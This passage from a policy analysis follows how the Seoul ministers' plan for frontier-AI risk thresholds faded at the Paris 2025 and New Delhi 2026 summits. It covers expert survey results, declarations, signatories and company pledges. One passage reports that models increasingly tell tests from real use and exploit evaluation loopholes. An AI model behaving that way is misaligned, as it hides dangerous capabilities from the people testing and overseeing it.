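The experts clearly rejected the arrangement the companies had agreed to in Seoul, under which each company sets its own thresholds. They also gave a score of −1.03 to having companies set thresholds for now and governments take over later. They did not want governments to act alone either, and preferred panels. This preference fits the ministers' plan to work with companies, civil society and academics, although nobody had convened such a panel for the ministers.

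Respondents disagreed most about training compute. They agreed that it should never be the only measure of unacceptable risk (1.20) and moderately supported using it to select systems for closer examination (0.68). They were next most divided on whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development, with 21.7 percent neither agreeing nor disagreeing. On whether thresholds should be numerical, 32.2 percent were neutral, the highest proportion for any statement.

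Schuett and colleagues write in their summary that the experts did not agree on what companies should do after crossing a threshold, apart from disclosing it, but their figures suggest more agreement. Public disclosure scored 0.81, lower than adding safeguards after a model crosses a capability threshold (1.23) or notifying an independent public body (1.16). Pausing scored 0.83 if a company could not provide adequate safeguards and 1.27 if a model had crossed a red line. The experts split evenly on the narrower question of whether a risk threshold should work as a strict rule.

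On average, respondents from the private sector slightly opposed using training compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). They were also less supportive of notifying a public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). More surprisingly, they were less worried about the limitations of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.46), so doubts about testing for thresholds were stronger outside the companies. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so a few different answers could have moved these averages.

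The public consultation had 45 participants, three of whom had also taken the survey. Twenty-five called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted other thresholds alongside it. Capability thresholds came up in 19 responses and risk thresholds in 13, though one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". For systems that exceed a threshold, the most common suggestions were continuous monitoring (15) and accountability or liability rules (13).

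Schuett and colleagues did not ask the experts whether thresholds are the right tool, or for which problems. They acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that questions about compute and capabilities may have steered respondents towards properties of models. Some respondents used the comment boxes to question whether thresholds suit advanced AI at all. The scores are good evidence of how these experts would design thresholds, but not of how strongly they wanted governments to adopt them. None of the 98 statements contains a specific limit that ministers could have discussed.

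### The session in Paris

AISI and the OECD held their joint session on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The two-hour session was an official side event, held as part of a scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The agenda, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists Agnes Delaborde, who chaired the summit's working group on safety, as giving one of the introductions and Karine Perset of the OECD as presenting the survey.

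Trager moderated two panels. The first, on whether to use thresholds, had speakers from the EU AI Office, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the non-profit SaferAI. Veronique Rouyer of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington University, joined them to describe other industries. The second, on setting thresholds in practice, had speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and Humane Intelligence. The agenda mentioned the Seoul ministers' ambition but listed no minister as a speaker.

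The organisers' published account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, starts with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Some participants said a similar limit would be hard to set for frontier AI. The systems are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, so it is difficult to foresee what harm they could cause. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

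Several participants were concerned that organisations were translating levels of risk into model capabilities in different ways. A regulator might decide how much risk is acceptable, but a tester needs to know which capability corresponds to that risk. Participants also warned against applying the same standard to every risk, because there is a long record of cybercrime but not of autonomous behaviour by models. They acknowledged that "how safe is safe enough?" is partly a question of values, which a precise probability can hide.

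The organisers ended with open questions about how to assess each type of threshold, how to stop developers from gaming the assessment, how to build consensus between AI experts and others, and what should happen after a model crosses a threshold. They invited researchers to email ideas to the UK government. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by this time, but officials were still asking for help with the basic design.

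### The argument that thresholds were premature

The best argument for waiting to set thresholds is that nobody in early 2025 could reliably tell whether a model had crossed one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific assessment that the Seoul ministers had wanted before the French summit, appeared in January. Its list of open questions included "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?"

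Most of the surveyed experts agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes it hard to set and evaluate risk thresholds (1.23), and that the limitations of model evaluations cause the same problem for capability thresholds (1.21). They also agreed that many risks lack an accepted threat model, meaning an account of how a capability could lead to harm (1.06), and that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). A government that declared a threshold crossed might therefore not have known what to require of the developer.

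Setting the wrong threshold can also do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. It reports that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold agreed in Paris and based only on training compute would have missed much of this progress.

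A general-purpose model is also difficult to fit into the aviation approach, as the following illustrative calculation shows. It uses Bengio and colleagues' figure of at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. The other figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

If all 700 million people used the same model and each had ten conversations with it a week, there would be 7 billion conversations a week, or 364 billion a year. If regulators copied the aviation figure of one catastrophe per billion, applying it to conversations, they would allow 364 catastrophes a year. To allow only one in a hundred years, they would have to set the limit at about one per 36 trillion conversations.

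Nobody could confirm from watching a model in use that it met this limit, because developers replace their models long before enough time has passed. It would take about 300 years at this level of use, without a single catastrophe, to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than one catastrophe a century on average.

Regulators would therefore have to estimate the risk. Nearly all conversations with the model are harmless, so the risk of deliberate misuse depends on the few people who attempt an attack. The number of extra successful attacks each year is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by how much the model raises each person's chance of success.

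| Illustrative assumptions and results | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attempt an attack each year | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| Added chance of success per person, in percentage points | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Extra successful attacks | One in about 1,400 years | One in about 14 years | Seven a year |
| Extra risk per conversation | 1 in 520 trillion | 1 in 5.2 trillion | 1 in 52 billion |

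The model meets the limit of one catastrophe a century under the low assumptions but not under the middle ones. The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, and regulators would have little data for choosing between them. Yet even under the high assumptions, with seven successful attacks a year, the model would easily meet the aviation limit of one in a billion.

Conversations are also a misleading unit. If the number of harmless conversations doubled, the risk per conversation would halve even though there would be just as many attacks, so a developer would find a limit per conversation easier to meet as it gained customers. A rate per flight-hour works in aviation because each extra hour of flying adds roughly the same risk.

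### The replies

The calculation is a strong objection to a limit per use, but regulators could set a different kind of limit, such as one on expected harm per year. This would solve the problem of the unit, though regulators would still have to estimate the number of attackers and how much the model helps them.

Some participants in Paris compared AI with nuclear power, which partly answers the objection. People discussed thresholds for reactors even though the technology was new and there had been few accidents. But a reactor does one job, and engineers can study how it might fail, whereas a general-purpose model can help with anything from homework to a cyberattack. The comparison also supports discussing thresholds early, as the OECD did, more clearly than adopting them early.

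Interim thresholds can be qualitative and need no probability, as the Centre for Future Generations argued in its proposals for Paris. The Seoul ministers had already described two dangerous capabilities in words, and had planned to define capabilities as well as levels of risk. Raman and colleagues similarly called for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". The surveyed experts gave only modest support to numerical thresholds, but agreed strongly that thresholds should allow for uncertainty, for example through safety margins (1.38), and be updated regularly (1.47). Testing remains a problem for qualitative thresholds, however.

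Governments could also have agreed on procedures without agreeing on where any threshold should lie. They could have promised that outsiders could verify a company's assessment, or that companies would notify a public body when a model crossed a threshold. Both had clear support in the survey, and neither depends on an estimate of risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a December 2024 survey of 76 experts, also found support for such procedures. At least 91 percent of the experts considered each of 27 safety measures technically feasible, and between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective. Their answers do not settle which audit result should stop a release, but governments could have required the audits while experts worked on that question.

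More research also would not have settled how much risk the public should bear, which is a question of values. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Elected governments do, so scientific uncertainty only partly justifies ministers' decision to wait.

### The evidence since Paris

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) says that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This strengthens the doubts about capability thresholds but also weakens the case for waiting, since a government that postponed a decision in 2025 until testing improved would have had less reliable tests a year later. Several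 companies did act under uncertainty in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Company thresholds have a related weakness. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many company frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects, and the differences between frameworks reflect the early stage of the field. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, listed "dangerous capability thresholds" among the practical ways to reduce serious failures. But he described global risk management frameworks as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence, and wanted governments to address those gaps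 alongside innovation.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to work out minimum thresholds that could apply to every company. For deliberate misuse, they calculated expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. They subtracted the harm that would occur without AI to find the harm AI adds, then adjusted the result for how the developer releases the model. Public access through an online service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. A model can therefore exceed a threshold under one form of release but not under another.

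Anterola and colleagues found the method workable for cyberattacks, but the inputs were very uncertain. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For comparison, the FBI's complaints centre recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. They describe their figures for attack volumes, success rates and the effects of release as illustrative, and would replace them with expert estimates and audited data.

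For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. This was the area where the Seoul ministers had been most specific. A government that insisted on a figure before adopting a biological threshold would still have been waiting more than two years after Seoul. For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues avoided estimating harm. They proposed measuring the usual rate of AI progress and treating a model as over the threshold if it breaks that trend.

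## How the Paris summit of February 2025 treated thresholds

The statement that governments adopted in Paris on 11 February 2025 contains no thresholds and no plan to develop them. France and India, which co-chaired the summit, had both signed the Seoul ministers' plan nine months earlier. They used the summit mainly to promote investment, wider access to AI, and work on its effects on energy and jobs. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, though neither gave the missing thresholds as a reason.

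### The draft and the final statement

The summit statement changed little in its last days. *Leaked*, an article that the AI newsletter Transformer published in the week before the summit, reproduces a full draft dated 30 January. The French presidency released the final version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February. The only paragraph about safety is identical in both versions.

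In that paragraph the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of news and other public information, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the final statement. "Safe" and "safety" appear elsewhere, but only in lists of desirable qualities or of topics for a "global reflection" on governance.

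The safety paragraph is the same in the leaked draft, the final text and the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy for delegations dated 7 February. The drafters were still adjusting other parts of the text, and one sentence about governance differs in the Council's copy. There the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", whereas in the other two versions they only take note of discussions in international forums.

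"Note" is a weak verb in diplomacy. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, describes it as close to ignoring something and far from endorsing it. The phrase "voluntary commitments" fits the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments better than the ministers' plan, which was worded more cautiously. On that reading, governments noted what companies had promised and did not mention their own plan.

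The table compares what the two groups of governments wrote about the safety of advanced AI. The leaked draft and the final statement share a column because they do not differ on any of these points.

| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, draft and final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk thresholds | Plan to identify them and develop proposals before the French summit | Nothing |
| Dangerous capabilities | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight | Nothing |
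| Outside evaluation of frontier models | Governments have an "increasing role" in promoting it | Nothing |
| AI safety institutes | Plan to share best practices and work on testing guidelines | Nothing |
| International scientific report on AI safety | Look forward to the final version | Nothing |
| Voluntary safety commitments | Nothing | "Note" them |
| Information integrity | Nothing | Promise to keep addressing the risks |

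The omissions therefore went well beyond thresholds. The Paris signatories left out the scientific report but reaffirmed their support for a separate scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, both under the United Nations.

### What governments launched in Paris

The most concrete item in the statement is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is meant to support shared resources such as data, computing power and open models, and to reduce duplication between existing projects. Its nine founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, six of which had signed the Seoul ministers' statement. The *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, also links to an Élysée announcement of a partnership for public-interest AI among governments, philanthropic organisations and technology companies.

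The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study how much power AI uses. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced that it would open on 10 April, according to the sustainability organisation Climate Action. France, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Environment Programme also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which the programme describes as a forum for dialogue and joint projects. The signatories also called for a network of observatories to help them anticipate how AI will change work.

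Governments knew little about AI's effects on jobs and electricity demand, so they set up bodies to collect evidence. They could have treated thresholds the same way, for example by asking the OECD, which had not yet published its expert survey, to bring proposals to the next summit.

The signatories also did not set a later date for the work on thresholds. The upcoming events they listed were a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics in Thailand, China's World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. They did not list the next summit in their own series, and it was not certain that there would be one. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in *France's AI Action Summit* that some European officials were considering asking for no more summits because this one had produced so few tangible results.

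### The other official documents

The report of the summit's working group on governance does not mention thresholds, although it was the most likely of the documents accompanying the summit statement to include them. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, published their conclusions. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes an attempt to map what AI governance should cover, from technical standards and ethics guidelines to safety frameworks.

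The co-chairs reported "important exchanges, albeit inconclusive" on whether different countries' standards and policies could work together, and on how to reconcile international rules with national preferences. Shared thresholds would have raised both problems. Singh and Verdier recommended building consensus on what governance is needed before designing a framework. They did not publish their review of existing governance initiatives, because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check what organisations had reported about themselves.

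The hosts had raised expectations slightly before the summit. The section on trusted AI in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said the deliverables would cover "identifying and controlling the serious risks that could result from malicious use" and described the summit as an opportunity to take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments. The section does not mention thresholds, but a deliverable about serious misuse could have included them. The final statement has no passage on malicious use and no annex assessing the companies' pledges. Many companies had published safety frameworks by then, but according to CSIS none presented its framework at the summit, where companies talked about innovation and new products.

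The remaining documents covered other subjects. The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) was about employment, and separate agreements covered sustainability and cybersecurity. The UK and OECD side event on 7 February dealt with thresholds but produced no text for leaders to adopt.

### The hosts' reasons

France had planned a different kind of summit from the start. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page lists three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less environmental harm, and effective and inclusive global governance. The programme had five themes: public-service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was one part of the trust theme.

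The Paris summit was meant partly to widen participation. The British had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from some 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Many of these countries have no company near the frontier, and their governments have more immediate reasons to care about access to computing power and models in their own languages than about the point at which an American developer should stop a release. CSIS pointed out that the larger guest list also made consensus harder.

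President Emmanuel Macron also wanted investment. He announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France over several years and advertised the country's nuclear electricity to companies planning data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, presented a plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged. Macron also defended regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In his closing speech he argued for less red tape but enough regulation to make AI trustworthy, the German broadcaster DW reported.

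Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, gave the most direct explanation of why safety had a smaller place there. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. In an interview shortly before the summit, she made the narrower claim that there was currently no evidence that an AI system could escape human control. She used the phrase about science fiction to describe the mood in late 2023, when the Bletchley summit took place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT and similar tools. Her comment on evidence did not extend to help with making weapons, the Seoul ministers' most specific example of a severe risk.

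Bouverot also said that companies had already made quite a lot of commitments, and that she wanted to make these compatible with one another and with existing rules before seeking new ones. She thought the summit should work from whatever scientific consensus existed. There was little consensus on thresholds, which the scientific report published in January had listed among its open questions. But the consensus on AI's effects on employment was not much firmer, and the hosts still gave work its own theme.

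### The defence of the new agenda

Some commentators thought France had corrected a mistake. The eTrade for all article treats the change of subject as a success because it moved the discussion from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, concentrated markets and the public good. It praises the call for "avoiding market concentration" as explicit and strong, and says the deliberate choice of a modest "statement" over a "declaration" was compatible with real progress.

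Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* goes further and attacks the term "AI safety" itself. It argues that policymakers adopted the term because its vagueness let them discuss real problems, such as national security, cybersecurity and disinformation, while placating people who feared human extinction. Dropping the term, it argues, would let governments deal with those problems under their proper names.

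This argument works better against the general theme of the Bletchley summit than against the Seoul ministers' thresholds. A model that helps a terrorist produce a nerve agent is a national-security problem, whatever one thinks of extinction. If governments had dropped only the vocabulary of AI safety, the weapons threshold would have been among the first things they kept. The Paris signatories dropped the substance too, and they set no limits on the immediate harms that the defenders cared about. On energy and work, they offered little more than observatories.

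*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the UN, the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI were already working on the wider social effects of AI and on sharing its benefits, and that the Bletchley summit complemented this work. By broadening the agenda, France added one more forum for those subjects and took time away from severe risks, which had the fewest forums. Defenders of the broader agenda could reply that many of the countries in Paris had not been invited to Bletchley or Seoul and had little reason to accept an agenda set without them.

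### Who signed

The published lists of signatories differ. The French presidency's first list has 58 numbered entries, but two of them are Estonia. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency said on the day that more countries could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Climate Action later counted 61.

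On the Canadian list, 21 of the 27 states that signed the Seoul ministers' statement also signed in Paris, as did the EU. The other six are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. One or more of the first four may be among the later additions.

France, India, South Korea and 18 other governments signed the Paris statement, which left out their own plan on thresholds. The other 37 signatories, including China, Brazil and South Africa, had never signed that plan. The hosts would have had to persuade all 37 to endorse it to reaffirm it in a joint statement. The 21 could still have issued their own text. Nine governments had founded the public-interest platform without waiting for the rest, and in Seoul the leaders and the ministers had issued separate documents, each with a different group of signatories.

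The first French list also includes organisations, among them the OECD, UNESCO, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the 20 companies that had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is on it.

### The American refusal

The United States had signed the Seoul plan under President Biden. President Trump had been in office for three weeks when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, then added, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

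Vance made four points. He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. He argued that excessive regulation could destroy the industry as it was taking off. He wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and censorship, and he wanted it to create jobs for American workers. He complained specifically about European laws already in force, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. None of his four points was about thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

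Vance was hostile to the thinking behind thresholds. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *Read* put at the top of its transcript. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, also reports his qualification that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

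One of Vance's arguments bears directly on thresholds. He said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. Compliance costs do favour large companies. For example, a start-up may not be able to pay for the volunteers and specialists needed for an uplift study like the one the Berkeley team proposed. But the Seoul plan covered only frontier models, and nearly all their developers are large or well funded. The objection is stronger for small companies that adapt a powerful open model, since they might have to repeat tests the original developer had already done.

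The US government gave no official reason for not signing, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, reported that the government had declined to explain. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The newsletter Transformer had expected this, based on the draft. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that Britain should consider declining too if the Americans did.

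The reported objections were all to wording in the statement. A passage on thresholds would have given Washington another reason to refuse to sign, because it would have committed the United States to more multilateral work on limits for an industry that Vance wanted governments to leave alone.

### The British refusal

Britain did not sign the summit communique. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign the separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans and said the text did not reflect its policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*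 (2025).

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said it was hard to identify what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the government's refusal to sign because it questioned how the statement's environmental aims fitted with the industry's need for energy, and because it wanted Britain to keep working closely with the United States.

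Both British complaints could cover thresholds, which are a practical part of governance and which the Seoul ministers had tied to chemical and biological weapons, a national-security matter. The national-security complaint was probably not about military AI, because a footnote limits the statement to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits", both of which Britain had hosted or co-hosted. The eTrade for all article similarly attributes Britain's refusal to disappointment that the summit had sidelined AI safety, on which Britain had based much of its digital diplomacy.

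The public record does not confirm this reading. British ministers had announced the threshold plan in Seoul and could easily have objected to its absence, but they kept to general terms. When Lord Effingham asked in the House of Lords in July 2025 why Britain had not signed, Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, replied in a letter that repeated the February wording almost exactly. She added that the government wanted to bring forward AI legislation that would fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". She did not mention thresholds or the Seoul plan.

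By January 2026, thresholds seem to have become a matter for parts of the British government other than the science department. That month, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about AI and weapons of mass destruction, Kanishka Narayan (2026) explained that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage these risks, "including defining thresholds for harm". Narayan's own department, for science and technology, whose head had presented the Seoul plan, does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in other departments' areas.

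## How the New Delhi summit of February 2026 treated thresholds

The 90 states that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi agreed on no thresholds and no plan to develop any. The declaration does not contain the words "threshold", "frontier", "severe", "risk" or "safety". It also does not refer to the earlier summits, whereas governments in Paris had noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China.

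### One working group out of seven

India built the summit around three themes, or "Sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven pillars, or "Chakras" (human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth and social good). Each pillar had a working group that India chaired with partners from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Only one of the seven groups covered safety, which had been the subject of the first summit in the series.

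Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were governments and international organisations, and no company took part. The group met officially in Chennai in December 2025. The invitation, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), gives the shared goal as "operationalizing AI safety and governance principles" to suit local conditions. The group chose means other than thresholds to pursue that goal.

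It produced two documents. The first is a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of benchmarks, testing protocols and good practice for people who deploy AI where money or data is scarce. Governments did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop its own material, so for now it will only gather what others have made. It had not opened four months after the summit. The second document is a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It sets out the issues that a national AI policy should address, including regulation, training and the supply of computing power.

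Ravindran described both documents to Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast with a machine-generated transcript. He said the group had deliberately avoided writing anything prescriptive. He argued that countries differ too much for a universal policy and that hardly any of the 22 would have endorsed one. He did not mention thresholds when describing either document, but his reasoning would have ruled them out because they are prescriptive.

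That reasoning is sound for most of what a national AI policy covers, since governments can reasonably differ on how hospitals or schools use AI. It is less convincing for the Seoul ministers' example of chemical weapons, because a model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent can do so in any country. Countries may still accept different levels of that risk, as the Berkeley researchers had argued, but a government can hardly choose a level without knowing whether a model has the capability.

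India's format also allowed a smaller group of states to go further, because governments could endorse side documents separately from the declaration. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an Indian think tank's analysis, this opt-in approach allowed nearly 100 countries to take part without agreeing on a single binding text. Twenty-two countries signed a charter on access to AI resources, 20 countries and UNICEF joined an alliance on inclusion, and 24 countries endorsed principles for training workers. As in Paris, the Seoul states could have issued their own text on thresholds. Twenty-five of them endorsed the declaration, more than the number of countries that signed any of these side documents. None of the twelve documents in the organisers' list, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, has thresholds, red lines or severe risks in its title.

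### The draft and the declaration

Governments settled the wording of the declaration before the summit opened on 16 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a "revised" draft sent to national delegations on 10 February, differs from the published version only in small corrections, such as changing "in complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and removing a blank space for the number of countries. Fortune reports that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, but the delay brought no substantive changes to the text.

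The paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI" is identical in the draft and the final version, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of endorsers. In it, governments describe "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as foundational to trust and to the technology's benefits, and say that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. Finally, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note.

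The phrase about industry-led measures comes closest to addressing thresholds. Company safety frameworks are voluntary measures led by industry, and the Seoul pledges require them to contain thresholds. Governments recognised the "importance" of such measures, which is more approving than "note", the verb they used in Paris. But the phrase could cover almost any voluntary practice, such as labelling AI-generated images, and it sets no expectation for companies that have no framework.

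The phrase "potential security aspects" is vaguer than anything in the Seoul statement, where ministers named weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The governments in New Delhi did not specify a danger, a kind of model or a victim. The declaration's heading uses "secure", although the working group had "safe" in its name. The British and American governments had made a similar change a year earlier, when they removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

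The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, in connection with all seven pillars. Governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the initiatives that the working groups prepared. They set no deadlines and assigned no tasks to finish before the next summit, whereas the Seoul ministers had at least named a date for their work on thresholds.

### Who endorsed it

The Indian foreign ministry lists 92 signatories: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier counts were lower because governments kept joining. The day before publication, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. All G7 members endorsed the text.

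The list includes 25 Seoul states (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) and 65 others that had never agreed to the threshold plan. Those 65 include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, so a text that satisfied everyone was unlikely to contain much about limits on AI. The Seoul passage in which ministers cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540 might still have survived. The resolution already obliges every UN member not to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and governments that accept this duty could have recognised that an AI model should not provide the same help.

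Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to endorse the Paris one, which it had criticised on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text contains no more on either subject, apart from the clause about potential security aspects. If Britain had refused in Paris because governments had dropped severe risks, it had the same reason to refuse in New Delhi. The New Delhi text was at least easier for Washington to accept, which supports the view, rejected by Downing Street, that Britain had been following the Americans.

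### The companies' new pledges

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February. Their name is similar to that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, but their contents have almost nothing in common.

Under the first pledge, companies will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form to help governments make policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. Under the second, companies will work with governments on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Each company can choose its own evaluation tools and methods.

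| | Seoul, 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments | New Delhi, 2026: Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Economic effects of AI, and its quality outside the major languages |
| What companies publish | A safety framework with thresholds | Aggregated data on how people use their systems |
| What companies test | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | How well a model works across languages and cultures |
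| Consequence of a bad result | More safeguards or, in the extreme, no development or deployment | None announced |
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 11 on the fullest list |

The published lists of companies vary. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* adds Amazon and Cohere. Ravindran said that two companies had declined to sign, without naming them, and that the organisers had kept the guarantees light.

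All seven foreign companies on the longer list had also made the Seoul pledges, which remained in place. The four Indian developers had not, and the summit would have been a natural occasion to ask them to do so and to check how well the others had kept their promises on thresholds. Perrigo (2026), in the Time article *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, observed that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention what earlier summits had attempted on AI risks.

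Ravindran defended the usage pledge as a safety measure in its own right, arguing that governments cannot know which problems to worry about until somebody measures them. He counts some job displacement as a safety problem because he does not think AI is ready to act independently in the roles it may take over. Usage data could in principle also help with severe risks, since AI companies are among the few organisations that could count attempts at misuse. But the companies promised information about work and productivity, and aggregated figures on those subjects will not reveal a few dozen would-be attackers.

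The second pledge has a similar gap. As India announced it, the pledge is about making AI useful to more people. Tests in Hindi or Swahili could also show whether safeguards that work in English fail in other languages, which would matter to anyone deciding whether a developer has mitigated a severe risk.

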